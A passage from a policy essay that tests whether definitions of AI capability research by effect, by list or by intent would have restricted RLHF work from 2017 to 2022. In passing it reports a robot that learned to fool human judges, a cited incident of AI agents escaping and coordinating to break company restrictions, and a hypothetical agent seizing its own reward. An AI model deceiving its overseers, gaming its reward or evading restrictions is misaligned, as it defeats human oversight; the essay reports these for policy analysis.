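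The comparison is good evidence against using loss alone. It is weaker evidence about RLHF in particular, because o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which learned largely by practising problems with checkable answers. But it does show that a measure taken before post-training can miss large gains. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, draws the same lesson from OpenAI's data. Loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so he attributes OpenAI's progress in that period almost entirely to post-training and reasoning models.

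*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, before the decline became seven times faster. Chatbots became a mass product during those slow years, but a regulator watching only log-perplexity would have seen very little change.

Kaplan has two further objections, according to 凤凰网. Developers could make the loss look worse while barely reducing the model's real abilities, and a limit on pretraining would push them towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of unintended behaviour. The second objection would have applied to RLHF in 2022, because restricting research that lowers loss would have given companies a strong reason to move their money into post-training.

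Even comparing losses takes some care, because models read text in fragments called tokens, and companies divide words differently. If two models predict a passage equally well but one cuts it into 50% more tokens, that model's loss per token is a third lower. Davidmanheim raises this problem for comparisons between OpenAI and Anthropic, and reports that OpenAI staff quickly replied that one can adjust for it. Zach Stein-Perlman makes a more basic complaint in a comment on the post, asking whether OpenAI means to allow all post-training. He adds that limits on finished models leave companies free to accumulate better algorithms, the gap Article VIII is meant to close.

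Pachocki left room for "other measurements". Kaplan suggests tracking a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last two would have been irrelevant to InstructGPT in March 2022. The first raises the earlier difficulty again, since the answer depends on which tests go into the overall score.

### Measuring the side effects of safety research

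Safety researchers have worked on the closely related problem of telling whether their own work also makes AI more capable. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) argues that safety research should improve safety while adding as little as possible to general capabilities, and calls the unwanted gains "capabilities externalities." The paper's questionnaire for researchers includes a question on whether their work advances general abilities. Its examples of these abilities include reasoning and planning, but also helpfulness and carrying out clear instructions.

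By that standard, InstructGPT clearly counts as capability research. The imagined regulator could not have used the questionnaire, which appeared in June 2022, three months after the last decision date and five months before ChatGPT. Still, it shows that people in AI safety could classify instruction-following as a general capability without knowing what ChatGPT would do. However, the questionnaire relies on the researcher's judgment and provides no way to measure the size of a gain.

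In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the overlap between safety benchmarks and capability. They statistically combined each of many language models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model. Then they calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability. When the match is close, a better safety score may just mean that the model is more capable. They found a close match for many safety benchmarks, including some based on which answers people prefer.

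A correlation across models is useful for judging a benchmark but less useful for judging a method, because it doesn't show what happens when someone applies RLHF to one of those models. It also requires many comparable models, which a regulator in 2017 or 2020 did not have. A more direct test is to measure the same model before and after the safety work, as Bai and colleagues did in April 2022. Kaplan's figures for GPT-4o and o1 are a rough version of this test. They show a gain of 15.5 points at nearly constant loss, although the two models differ in other ways.

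Some effects would be hard to classify even with a perfect experiment. Making up less information made InstructGPT both safer for people relying on its summaries and better at summarising. One could count this improvement only as safety and subtract it from the capability gain, or count it as both. If most of RLHF's effects had been like this, no measurement could have separated its safety benefit from its capability gain, because they would have been the same change in behaviour.

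### Judging effects in advance

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* (Hernández, 2025), written by a lawyer, rejects definitions by outcome altogether. It objects to any rule that bans artificial general intelligence (AGI) by describing it as whatever could lead to human extinction. Such a rule cannot apply until the damage is done, and then nobody is left to enforce it. Hernández also doubts that vague wording would hold up against company lawyers, who would look for its limits as they now do with tax law. She argues that society can live with a tax rule that companies mostly avoid, but not with an AGI ban that is "80% avoided".

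She models her proposal on nuclear arms control, which sets thresholds for materials and activities, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. For AI, she suggests thresholds for dangerous abilities, for example autonomous replication and systematic deception. Breaching a threshold would be an offence whether or not anyone intended or suffered harm. InstructGPT had neither ability to any worrying degree, so such a rule would have allowed RLHF at all three dates. That may be the right result if the only aim is to prevent AGI, but the rule would not restrict the gradual improvement of methods.

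Her argument does not defeat the sample effect rule or Article VIII, because both concern *expected* effects. A regulator can conclude that a method will probably make chatbots better before any chatbot has millions of users. But her argument does show how much then depends on the forecast. To make that forecast, one commenter on her post proposes running small experiments with a new kind of model, working out how its abilities grow with size, and allowing larger versions only if the projection stays below the danger level.

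That procedure could have produced the wrong answer for RLHF. In Bai and colleagues' tests, RLHF lowered the scores of small models and raised those of large ones. A regulator who allowed tests only on small models would have seen a loss of ability, expected the same in larger models, and approved the method as harmless. Human preferences would have given a better forecast, because people already preferred the outputs of small RLHF models in 2020. But the regulator would have had to know beforehand which of the two trends to trust.

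Vagueness may be easier to manage than bad forecasts. Another commenter, who works in Tokyo, says Japan's tax authority is willing to punish companies that follow the letter of the law but defeat its purpose. It publishes answers to companies' questions to give them some guidance, but doesn't let those answers protect companies that act in bad faith. This is one person's account, and Hernández replies that multinationals could move their riskiest work abroad. Still, the Research Controls division in the draft treaty could similarly answer questions about particular projects. Had it existed in September 2020, a research team could have asked it whether a summarisation project was exempt, and whether the exemption would still hold if they moved on to dialogue.

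The regulator could also put the burden of proof on the researchers. One proposal in the same discussion treats every system as AGI unless its developers can verify that it is incapable. A critic replied that a similar definition of nuclear weapons would include a glass of tap water. Applied to research, this approach would have covered RLHF from the beginning, because in June 2017 Christiano and colleagues could hardly have proved that their method would never make general-purpose systems significantly more capable. But it would also have covered the transformer and almost any paper that year on training neural networks. An effect rule would therefore have had to restrict a large part of machine learning in order to restrict RLHF before its method was well known.

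## Definitions by list

Checking whether research is on a list is much easier for a regulator than forecasting its effects. In September 2020, two careful regulators could have disagreed about whether learning from human comparisons would make AI significantly more capable, but they would have had little trouble agreeing on whether a team was training a reward model. The team could also have known the answer before starting work. Such clarity matters when a mistake can lead to prison, or when a treaty's inspectors come from governments that distrust each other.

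Inspectors can also check training code for the methods on a list. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, anyone planning a training run above $10^{22}$ operations must first show inspectors all the training code and data. RLHF is easy to recognise in such code, because one model produces a score that the program uses to adjust another model. Nobody could tell from the code whether the resulting model will be "significantly" more capable. The treaty also provides for auditors inside high-risk organisations and interviews with researchers, and it is easier to ask a researcher about a named method than about superintelligence.

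A list can consist of forbidden methods, permitted methods, or traits that no finished system may have. Whether a ban would have caught RLHF depends on which kind of list the drafter chooses.

### Forbidden methods in 2017, 2020 and 2022

No government had a list of forbidden AI methods at any of the decision dates, so the lists below are reconstructions. Each entry is based on something that worried or impressed people at the time.

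| Date | Forbidden entry | Why a drafter might have included it | Further RLHF research covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Reinforcement learning systems that can learn many different tasks | One DeepMind program had learned dozens of Atari games, and another, AlphaGo, had just beaten the world's top-ranked Go player | Yes |
| | AI that designs other AI | Fear of runaway self-improvement; Google had announced software that designs neural networks | No |
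| | Software that finds and exploits security flaws unaided | Machines had hacked one another in a US military contest in 2016 | No |
| | Autonomous weapons | Thousands of researchers had signed an open letter against them in 2015 | No |
| September 2020 | Language models with more than 10 billion parameters | People could barely tell GPT-3's news articles from human ones | Only on larger models |
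| | Reinforcement learning agents that act in complex environments | Such agents had beaten the world champions at the video game Dota 2 | Probably not |
| | Realistic fake video and audio | Deepfakes had spread online | No |
| | AI that designs other AI | Kept from 2017 | No |
| March 2022 | Training language models with more than 100 billion parameters | Several companies had followed GPT-3 with models of this size | At full size, if fine-tuning counts as training |
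| | Models that write software | OpenAI's Codex and DeepMind's AlphaCode | Mostly not |
| | Models that design toxic molecules | Researchers had just reported that drug-discovery software proposed 40,000 of them in under six hours | No |
| | Language models that use the internet | OpenAI had trained one to search the web | Not for InstructGPT |

The 2017 list covers RLHF because it includes reinforcement learning. A drafter would have added that entry out of concern about systems that pursue a score regardless of what people want. Christiano and colleagues were trying to replace the score with people's judgments, so the entry would have restricted research on both the problem and a possible remedy. It would also have covered a lot of harmless work on robots that learn to walk and pick things up.

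A sensible regulator would probably have narrowed that entry after three years of complaints from roboticists. The 2020 version is about agents that act in complex environments. That doesn't sound like a program for summarising Reddit posts, even though Stiennon and colleagues trained theirs with a reinforcement learning algorithm. The 2017 wording would have covered a plan to extend the method to any task where people can compare outputs. Whether the list covered RLHF in 2020 would therefore have depended on whether the regulator had narrowed the entry for reasons unrelated to language models.

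The size limit in the 2020 list would have worked even worse. Ten billion parameters is between the sizes of GPT-3 and GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in full after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. In the summarisation experiments, the limit would have caught the supervised model with about 13 billion parameters but missed the RLHF model with 1.3 billion, whose summaries did better against the human ones. Size looked like a good entry because it had been the best guide to what a language model could do, but RLHF was making it less reliable.

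In March 2022, a regulator could have added RLHF to the list by name, citing the finding by Ouyang and colleagues that alignment work was a better investment than larger models. But adding it on those grounds would have required forecasting the method's effects, which a list was supposed to avoid. The regulator would also have asked researchers for advice, and many of those who knew the method best regarded it as safety work. It therefore seems unlikely that a list would have named RLHF before ChatGPT.

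These lists cover RLHF most clearly in 2017, when the evidence that it would improve general-purpose AI was weakest. An effect rule roughly reverses the order, covering RLHF more clearly at the later dates. Different drafters would have written different lists, and one who wrote "reinforcement learning" each time would have covered RLHF at all three dates, along with a large field of research that had little to do with it.

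### Permitted methods

A list of permitted methods forbids any new method until somebody approves it, so nobody has to foresee RLHF. The draft treaty's technical body would maintain such a list, called the AI Technique Whitelist. Training runs above $10^{22}$ operations could use only methods on the whitelist. Inspectors from the United States and China would have to be on site, check the code and give written approval, and either side could refuse. According to Scher and colleagues, a new method in the code would also be evidence that someone had done restricted research.

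The draft treaty's definition of training methods covers data selection, reinforcement learning algorithms and everything else in post-training, but not prompting, because prompting doesn't change the model's parameters. Anyone could have used a carefully written prompt to improve GPT-3's answers, while RLHF was the kind of method that would have needed approval.

In practice, RLHF would have been exempt because it used too little computing power. The largest InstructGPT run used about half the amount at which the whitelist begins to apply, and the 2017 and 2020 experiments used even less. The exemption for small runs is partly deliberate, since it spares hobbyists and small laboratories from asking permission. But it also means that researchers could develop a method completely in small runs and need approval only to use it in a large one.

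Suppose instead that a permitted list had applied to runs of every size in June 2017. It would certainly have included supervised learning, because the whole field would have stopped without it, and it might have included the standard reinforcement learning algorithms for games and simulated robots. RLHF combines the two. Training a reward model on comparisons is supervised learning, and the rest is ordinary reinforcement learning with an unusual source of reward. If new combinations of approved methods counted as approved, RLHF would have passed without review. If every new combination needed its own approval, a large share of machine learning papers would have needed it too, and reviewers would have had to pick out RLHF from thousands of applications.

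Whoever decided what went on a permitted list would probably have approved RLHF. The 2017 application would have described a cheap method, tested on Atari games, for getting machines to do what people want. Unless the approval was limited to particular uses, it would also have covered summaries in 2020 and chatbots in 2022. A permitted list guarantees that somebody decides on each new method, but how good the decision is depends on the same evidence everyone else has.

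### Forbidden traits

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) in September 2026. Its list instead describes AI systems, and the bill covers research only as part of developing one.

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Del Schlangen, quoting the bill in the libertarian magazine Reason, reports that this means any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and having any one of them is enough for a system to be banned. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another concerns hacking into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also mentions a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical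 or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify its own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even for use inside a company, and the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

Apart from the trait list, the bill would pause work on advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and rules. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that "advanced" means trained with $10^{25}$ operations or more. That is about 30 times the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3, so the pause would not have affected InstructGPT.

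Most of the traits wouldn't have affected it either. In March 2022, InstructGPT could not automate AI research or break into computers. Deception is harder to rule out. In its blog post on the 2017 work, OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to the human judges to be grasping it. If deceiving humans means causing them to believe something false, one of the earliest deep-learning systems trained on human comparisons had a forbidden trait. If it requires an intention to mislead, an inspector would have to establish what a neural network intends, and the list would lose much of the certainty it is supposed to provide.

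The words "could lead to" might widen the ban further. If courts treated the six traits as examples and the general phrase as the test, a prosecutor could argue that following instructions well is a step towards superintelligence, though the same argument would apply to almost any useful ability. If the six traits are the whole list, the phrase only explains why they are on it, and the ban covers RLHF only when it produces a system with one of them.

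Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, counts a system as superintelligent if it has the relevant abilities or if someone can "easily" modify it to have them. Full-size RLHF took 1.6% as much compute as training GPT-3, which an AI company would surely consider an easy modification. Under that wording, an extremely capable base model would be illegal before anyone applied RLHF to it, and a developer could not defend it by saying that it only continues text. This is a sensible way to deal with abilities that are present but hard to reach, and it moves the restriction from RLHF to the base model.

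A trait list could even increase the use of RLHF. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and companies already use preference learning to teach models to refuse dangerous requests. A model that refuses to help with a weapon may still have the "capacity" to help, because further training can often undo the refusals.

The sponsors argue that AI companies are losing control of their products. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) cites an incident in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The announcement also says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had promised to pause if their technology outran their safeguards, and that none had taken meaningful steps to do so. According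 to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes supporters of the bill who work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Schlangen's main objection is that the bill would outlaw models already in use. When the sponsors introduced it, they said that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI, and both abilities are on the list. Schlangen concedes that the meaning of "greatly accelerate" might be debatable, but "automate" has no such qualifier. The technology think tank ITIF objects more generally that the bill would give up medical and economic benefits because of predictions about what AI might become, and would hand China an advantage.

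If the sponsors' description of current models is accurate, Schlangen seems to be right about the text. That is a serious problem if the bill is meant to stop a future technology while leaving present ones alone, and Casar did say that it would not pause all AI systems. It is much less of a problem for someone who thinks the leading models are already too dangerous, since that person would want the list to cover them. Either way, if the list already forbids what a company sells, the company can't use it to find out in advance what it may build. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" aimed only at AI that builds better AI. It would remove most of the vague traits but keep the difficult one about accelerating research.

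### The biology list

US policy on dual-use biology shows what can happen to a list over more than a decade. Dual-use research is work with a legitimate purpose that someone could also use to cause harm, such as a study of how a virus spreads.

In late 2011, scientists and officials were arguing over experiments that had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. In March 2012, the US government issued a policy that combined two lists. One named 15 agents and toxins, including the Ebola virus, the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, and highly pathogenic bird flu. The other described seven kinds of experiment, such as making an agent more transmissible or resistant to treatment. Federally funded research on a listed agent needed review if it could be expected to produce one of the seven results. Reviewers then judged whether someone could directly misuse the work to cause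 serious harm. The policy could require extra precautions for such research but didn't ban it, much like the draft treaty's category of controlled research.

The first list was easier to apply than the second, which was a list of effects. A laboratory knows whether it has plague bacteria in its freezer, but it may not know whether an experiment will make them more transmissible. But the first list was incomplete. It contained no coronavirus, although SARS had killed hundreds of people in 2003, and the government had to cover risky coronavirus research through separate funding rules.

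A thorough revision in May 2024 replaced the 15 names with much larger official catalogues of dangerous organisms and expanded the seven kinds of experiment to nine. It also added a second category, defined by effect, for work that could produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, whether or not the starting organism was in a catalogue.

The new policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The order's definition covers research on any infectious agent or toxin, with no list of organisms, if the research could have significant consequences for society and seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes. These outcomes are nearly the same as the seven experiments of 2012. The White House had not published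 a replacement when the deadline passed in early September 2025.

The government first enlarged the list of names and then dropped it, but it kept the descriptions of harmful results in some form throughout. Names would probably be even less useful to AI regulators, because a developer can turn one technique into another by rewriting a few lines of code. Pathogens change too, but a biologist can't turn anthrax into a different species that easily.

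### How small changes defeat a list

RLHF has gone by more than one name. Christiano and colleagues wrote about "human preferences" in 2017, as did the team that applied the method to GPT-2, while the 2020 summarisation paper has "human feedback" in its title. An inspector would recognise the method under a different name. Changes to the method itself are a bigger problem, and researchers made several for ordinary technical reasons, even though there was no list to evade.

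WebGPT, OpenAI's web-searching model of December 2021, had a reward model trained on human comparisons. In its best version, the language model wrote 64 answers to a question and the reward model picked one. This used no reinforcement learning, so an entry for reinforcement learning would not have covered it. In 2022 OpenAI also sold text-davinci-002, a model it had trained to imitate answers written by people and answers from earlier models that labellers had given top marks. That process needs neither reinforcement learning nor a reward model, so even an entry for RLHF would not have covered it. Developers can also have an AI system judge the answers instead of people, in which case the feedback is not human.

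| Wording of the entry | InstructGPT | WebGPT's best version | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on language models | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Reward models trained on human comparisons | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Any training or selection based on judgments of a model's outputs | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The last wording is hard to get around, but it would also cover a programmer who reads through a spam filter's mistakes and retrains it on the corrected examples. Each attempt to close a gap brings in more work that nobody wanted to restrict. Scher and colleagues warn of a similar danger on a larger scale, where an agreement banning only machine learning might encourage researchers to invent other kinds of AI that don't meet the definition.

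The draft treaty addresses this by letting its officials change the categories of restricted research. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change them immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it. Since the council acts only by consensus, either country could block a permanent addition. The emergency power also covers limits on computing power and on clusters of chips, but the provision doesn't mention the whitelist, so an official could forbid a method faster than they could approve one.

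Thirty days is quick compared with the twelve years between the two biology policies. For RLHF, the relevant period is the nearly nine months between the InstructGPT paper, on 4 March 2022, and the release of ChatGPT, on 30 November. If a regulator revised its list once a year, and every month was equally likely, the chance of a revision in that period would be about $9/12$, or 75%. If it revised the list every four years, the chance would be about $9/48$, or 19%. A revision in that period would have helped only if the regulator had understood by then why the method mattered.

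Frequent updates also reduce the certainty that made a list attractive. A team could check the list in March, hire labellers in April and find in May that its project had become illegal. The regulator could allow projects already under way to finish, but a nine-month grace period starting with the InstructGPT paper would have given OpenAI enough time to release ChatGPT.

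## Definitions by intent

Lists and effect rules apply regardless of why people do research, so either can block work on the danger that justifies the ban. The obvious remedy is to exempt research intended to improve safety.

Without such an exemption, safety research could lose a lot, because it often requires studying capable models. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a pause would lower the quality of alignment research (work on making AI pursue the goals people intend) by confining it to GPT-4-level models or weaker. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* points out that a six-month pause gives researchers time but no better models to experiment on. Christiano expects most useful safety work to happen on systems that are already close to dangerous, since those can show the failures researchers need to study.

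*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if development goes twice as fast, each generation of AI is current for half as long, so safety researchers have half as long to learn from it. This is a good reason to slow capability research, but it gives no reason to slow safety research, so a rule that could separate the two becomes more attractive.

Such a rule might be worth having even if it leaked a little. The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that splits its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. In one variant, safety research also advances capability, with a fifth of the effect of computing power spent on capability directly. Suppose the company raises safety research from 5% to 14.5% of the total at its customers' expense, and leaves capability research at 50%. On Gan's formula, the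 pace of capability research changes by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.50 + 0.2 \times 0.145}{0.50 + 0.2 \times 0.05}} \approx 1.018,$$

an increase of about 1.8%. The extra safety research still cuts the probability of catastrophe in the model from 75% to about 59%. Both the 75% and the one-fifth are assumptions, and one-fifth may be much too low for a method like RLHF. The model also takes for granted that somebody can tell the two kinds of research apart, which Gan admits is harder than seeing how a company uses its chips.

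### Who wants a purpose test?

Many people want to protect safety research, but nobody seems to have proposed a law in which purpose is the only test. The closest thing is a definition by two philosophers, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?* They count a project as AI safety "just in case" it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI, and they include RLHF. However, they are describing an academic field, and they want it to include people who work on bias and privacy. As a legal exemption, their definition would cover a company that trains its chatbot not to reveal home addresses, no matter how much more capable the training made the chatbot.

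Policy proposals use purpose alongside other tests. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, would first set thresholds for which kinds of automated AI research are too risky. The government would encourage a company to move resources into making such research safer, or into spreading the benefits of existing AI, only after the company crossed a threshold. One critic of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues calls a ban on AI research a mistake because of its effect on alignment work. That critic would allow alignment research on the most capable models that people can study at minimal risk, which adds a safety condition to the purpose test.

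Scher and colleagues have a strong reason not to rely on intentions. They want an agreement that prevents anyone from creating superintelligence by accident, which a well-meaning researcher could still do. Other people can also use the results for their own purposes. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could help censors, warns of this but still opposes a halt to alignment research. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The case for stopping AI safety research* goes further, saying that "Alignment IS capabilities research" because an obedient machine is worth more to its owner. If that were always true, exempting alignment would leave very little for the ban to cover.

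### Why OpenAI's researchers worked on RLHF

Most of what is publicly known about the developers' motives comes from Christiano, who wrote his account after ChatGPT had made RLHF controversial. He had an interest in defending the work, although parts of his account fit what he had said publicly years earlier.

Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people rate a system's actions, perhaps with help from other AI, and to train the system towards the actions they rated highly. He also expected simple versions to run into trouble, because people find it hard to judge an action's consequences and because a system might behave well only until it was powerful enough not to.

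Christiano was more interested in methods that might fix these problems. One was iterated amplification, in which a person supervises an AI with the help of several copies of it, so the supervisor improves along with the system. But most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical even for easy tasks, so they had no interest in how it would fail on hard ones. He hoped a working version of RLHF would change their minds and provide components for the harder methods.

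When Christiano joined OpenAI full time in 2017, he considered testing the idea with a program in place of the human judges. Dario Amodei, then his manager and later a co-founder of Anthropic, convinced him that real human feedback would be more persuasive. Language models were already part of the plan. In mid-2017 Christiano's colleague Alec Radford helped him build a prototype with an older kind of language model, but the results didn't look good enough to pursue at a larger scale.

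Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI at about the same time and was even more convinced that alignment should be studied in language models. He wanted to start with RLHF and then try debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person decides who won. In 2018 he started the larger team that produced the GPT-2 experiments. After he left for DeepMind, Christiano took over, and the team refined RLHF in its 2020 summarisation work until it seemed ready for products.

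Some of the team then moved on to tasks that people can judge only with AI help, which was closer to Christiano's original aim. Others began putting RLHF into production. Ryan Lowe came to lead that work, which became a separate team and produced InstructGPT. Christiano left OpenAI in early 2021 to work on theory, and Jan Leike took over his old team. As far as Christiano knows, ChatGPT came from another team under John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models after GPT-3.

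A 2018 podcast interview supports the first half of this story. In it, Christiano described a tension between AI that works best and AI that reliably shares human values, and feared that competition would push companies towards the former. He also said his job included working out which capabilities researchers would need to build aligned AI, so an inspector searching his statements for the word "capabilities" would have found it.

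### The verdict at each date

The sample intent rule restricts research on training general-purpose AI systems unless its main documented purpose is to make them safer or make them do what people intend.

In June 2017, the rule would not have covered further work on robots and games, because those systems weren't general-purpose. It would have applied to the team's work on language models. But a research plan that gave Christiano's reasons would have qualified for the exemption, and so would the published paper, which cited concerns about AI that pursues the wrong objectives.

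The case was a little weaker by September 2020. Ziegler and colleagues had written the year before that their work mattered for both capability and safety, and the rule requires the regulator to pick the main purpose. The summarisation team could have replied that it chose summaries as a test case for the general problem that a model trained to imitate text may not do what its users want. A regulator would probably have accepted this reply, and there is good reason to think it was true.

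A rule that defined capability research by intent would almost certainly have exempted InstructGPT in March 2022, because its aim was to make a language model do what people intend. OpenAI's customers were paying for the same thing, and the team had recommended alignment to them as better value than a larger model. An exemption meant for safety research would therefore have covered the product's main selling point.

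The drafter could have removed those words and exempted only research to make AI "safer". Reducing made-up information was a safety gain, but it's doubtful that safety was the main purpose of a project built around customers' requests. The regulator could have exempted Leike's team and restricted Lowe's, but both teams worked for the same company with the same basic method, and Lowe's had grown out of Leike's. The company could have quickly put any improvement from the exempt team into its product.

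### Purpose, foresight and recklessness

Criminal law has long dealt with people who cause harm without aiming to. The Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute published for US states in 1962, distinguishes four states of mind. A person acts *purposely* if the result is their conscious object, and *knowingly* if they are practically certain it will follow. They act *recklessly* if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and *negligently* if they should have been aware of such a risk but weren't.

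Someone who blows up an aeroplane to collect the insurance on its cargo does not want the passengers to die, but no court would accept that as a defence. Anyone drafting a ban that exempts research by purpose has to decide whether to be as strict with a safety researcher who is fairly sure that a company will build a product on the results. The table applies four possible tests to further work on RLHF, taking "use" to mean use in commercial, general-purpose AI.

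| Test | June 2017 | September 2020 | March 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Exempt | Probably exempt | Exempt as the rule is worded; doubtful if only "safer" counts |
| Actual motive | Exempt | Probably exempt | Unclear, because several teams had different motives |
| Foreseeable use | Probably not covered | Probably covered | Covered |
| Recklessness | Not covered | Probably not covered | Depends on whether the risk was justified |

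The verdict on foreseeable use in 2020 rests partly on OpenAI's decision that June to start selling access to its language models. The service was already open, and the researchers had listed dialogue first among the method's applications, so it was easy to see how the method might be used. However, this test ignores motive, so a drafter who adopts it has more or less returned to a rule based on effects.

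The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would punish reckless violations. To prove recklessness, the regulator must show that researchers knew of the risk and went ahead without a good enough reason. By March 2022 the InstructGPT team knew that its method was commercially valuable and that people could misuse the result. Whether it had a good enough reason depends on how much RLHF improved safety, which is the question the exemption was meant to let the regulator avoid.

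The test also gives researchers a reason not to write about risks. Ouyang and colleagues discussed misuse openly, and a prosecutor could have quoted them to prove awareness. A team that had not mentioned misuse would have been harder to convict. A negligence standard would remove that advantage because it covers risks that people should have noticed. But it would also expose safety researchers to prosecution if their work turned out to be useful in a way that a court later found obvious.

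### How an inspector could check

The introduction to a paper is weak evidence of the research's purpose, because researchers write it last and for an audience. Decisions that required the company to give something up would be better evidence. An inspector could find out who asked for the project, which result would have made the team abandon it, and which part of the company received the finished model. For InstructGPT, the customers' prompts and the production team would have been better evidence of purpose than the word "alignment".

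Even people who know a researcher can disagree about motive. Christiano thinks Schulman just wanted to make useful things. A critic of RLHF, arguing with Christiano after ChatGPT's release, believed Schulman cared enough about safety that he would have dropped the work if someone had argued forcefully that it was removing an obstacle to commercial use. An inspector with a few interviews and some emails is unlikely to judge motive more accurately.

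*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) suggests a difference that an inspector could see from outside. Mainstream AI research demonstrates what a system can do, whereas alignment research has to show what nobody can make it do. By that standard, much of the RLHF record looks mainstream, since a backflip and a well-liked summary both show something a system can do. The InstructGPT team did measure toxic output, but found that its model produced more of it than GPT-3 when asked to. If Christiano's account of his reasons is right, this test would have misclassified his early work, because he needed to show that the method worked at all before anyone would study how it failed.

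Labels would become less reliable once they had legal value. A company could move its product researchers into a "safety" department, or describe a more persuasive chatbot as better aligned with its users. In Gan's model, if half of the 14.5% of computing power labelled as safety research really went to capability research, capability research would run about 7% faster, since $\sqrt{0.5725/0.50} \approx 1.07$, leaving aside any spillover from the genuine half. Genuine safety research's share of computing power would rise only from 5% to 7.25%.

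AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, aims to give companies less reason to pass off capability research as safety research. AI Futures Project expects regulators to struggle to tell the two apart, because companies know more than regulators and most research probably mixes both. The proposals would require companies to spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety research and to publish the results and code, with limited exceptions. A company that used this share for capability research would bear the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors. The minimum would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies wasted all of it on capability research, and would eventually rise to perhaps 25%.

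A rule requiring publication would deter a company that wanted to keep a discovery to itself, but OpenAI published its main RLHF papers without any such rule, which helped the method spread. The AI Futures Project also thinks the rule could harm safety, because companies may keep their best models and code out of experiments they have to publish. Its fallback is to have outside auditors check that the work was safety research and estimate how much the findings would improve the company's leading models. This again requires a judgment about the research's purpose, and also one about its effect.

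Christiano thinks researchers should justify a project by arguing that it helps with an important failure, rather than assume that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment. His examples include training models to give correct answers where human judges can't easily check them, and finding cases where a model has information but doesn't give it to its users. An inspector could likewise require the research plan to name a failure, explain why the proposed work might fix it, and state what result would count against the idea.

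The regulator could have written a list of failures by 2017. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper whose authors included Amodei, Christiano and Schulman, named five. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) summarises them as negative side effects, reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task), scalable oversight, safe exploration, and robustness when conditions change. Learning a goal from a small number of human judgments fits scalable oversight well, so the 2017 project would have passed, although three of the people who wrote the list stood to benefit from it.

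Whether a ban defined by intent would have covered InstructGPT depends on the experiment being inspected. A regulator could have exempted an experiment to reduce made-up information because it targets a clear failure that the team can measure. The same regulator could have restricted collecting more customer prompts to improve the model's marketing copy, which targets no such failure, even though both experiments used RLHF.

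This is a better test than the word "safety" in a project's title, but it still can't guarantee that exempt research won't advance capabilities. One of Christiano's critics imagines researchers who want to see whether an AI agent will learn to seize control of its own reward. Their first agent does, but a second, which loses reward whenever it comes close, doesn't. They then add a reward for exploring its surroundings, and the next agent behaves well for a long time, learns a great deal, and takes over the reward in a single attempt. The researchers have usefully demonstrated a named failure, but they have also shown that rewarding exploration makes agents more capable.

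## Did RLHF research do more harm than good?

If RLHF research made the world safer, a ban that stopped it would have been a mistake, however well the ban defined capability research. The most detailed public argument about this began in January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's release. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work, published a defence of his research on RLHF. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that the research had removed an obstacle to commercial use and helped start a race between Google and Microsoft. They soon agreed on roughly how much money was involved, but not on how much sooner powerful AI would arrive as a result.

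### Christiano's defence

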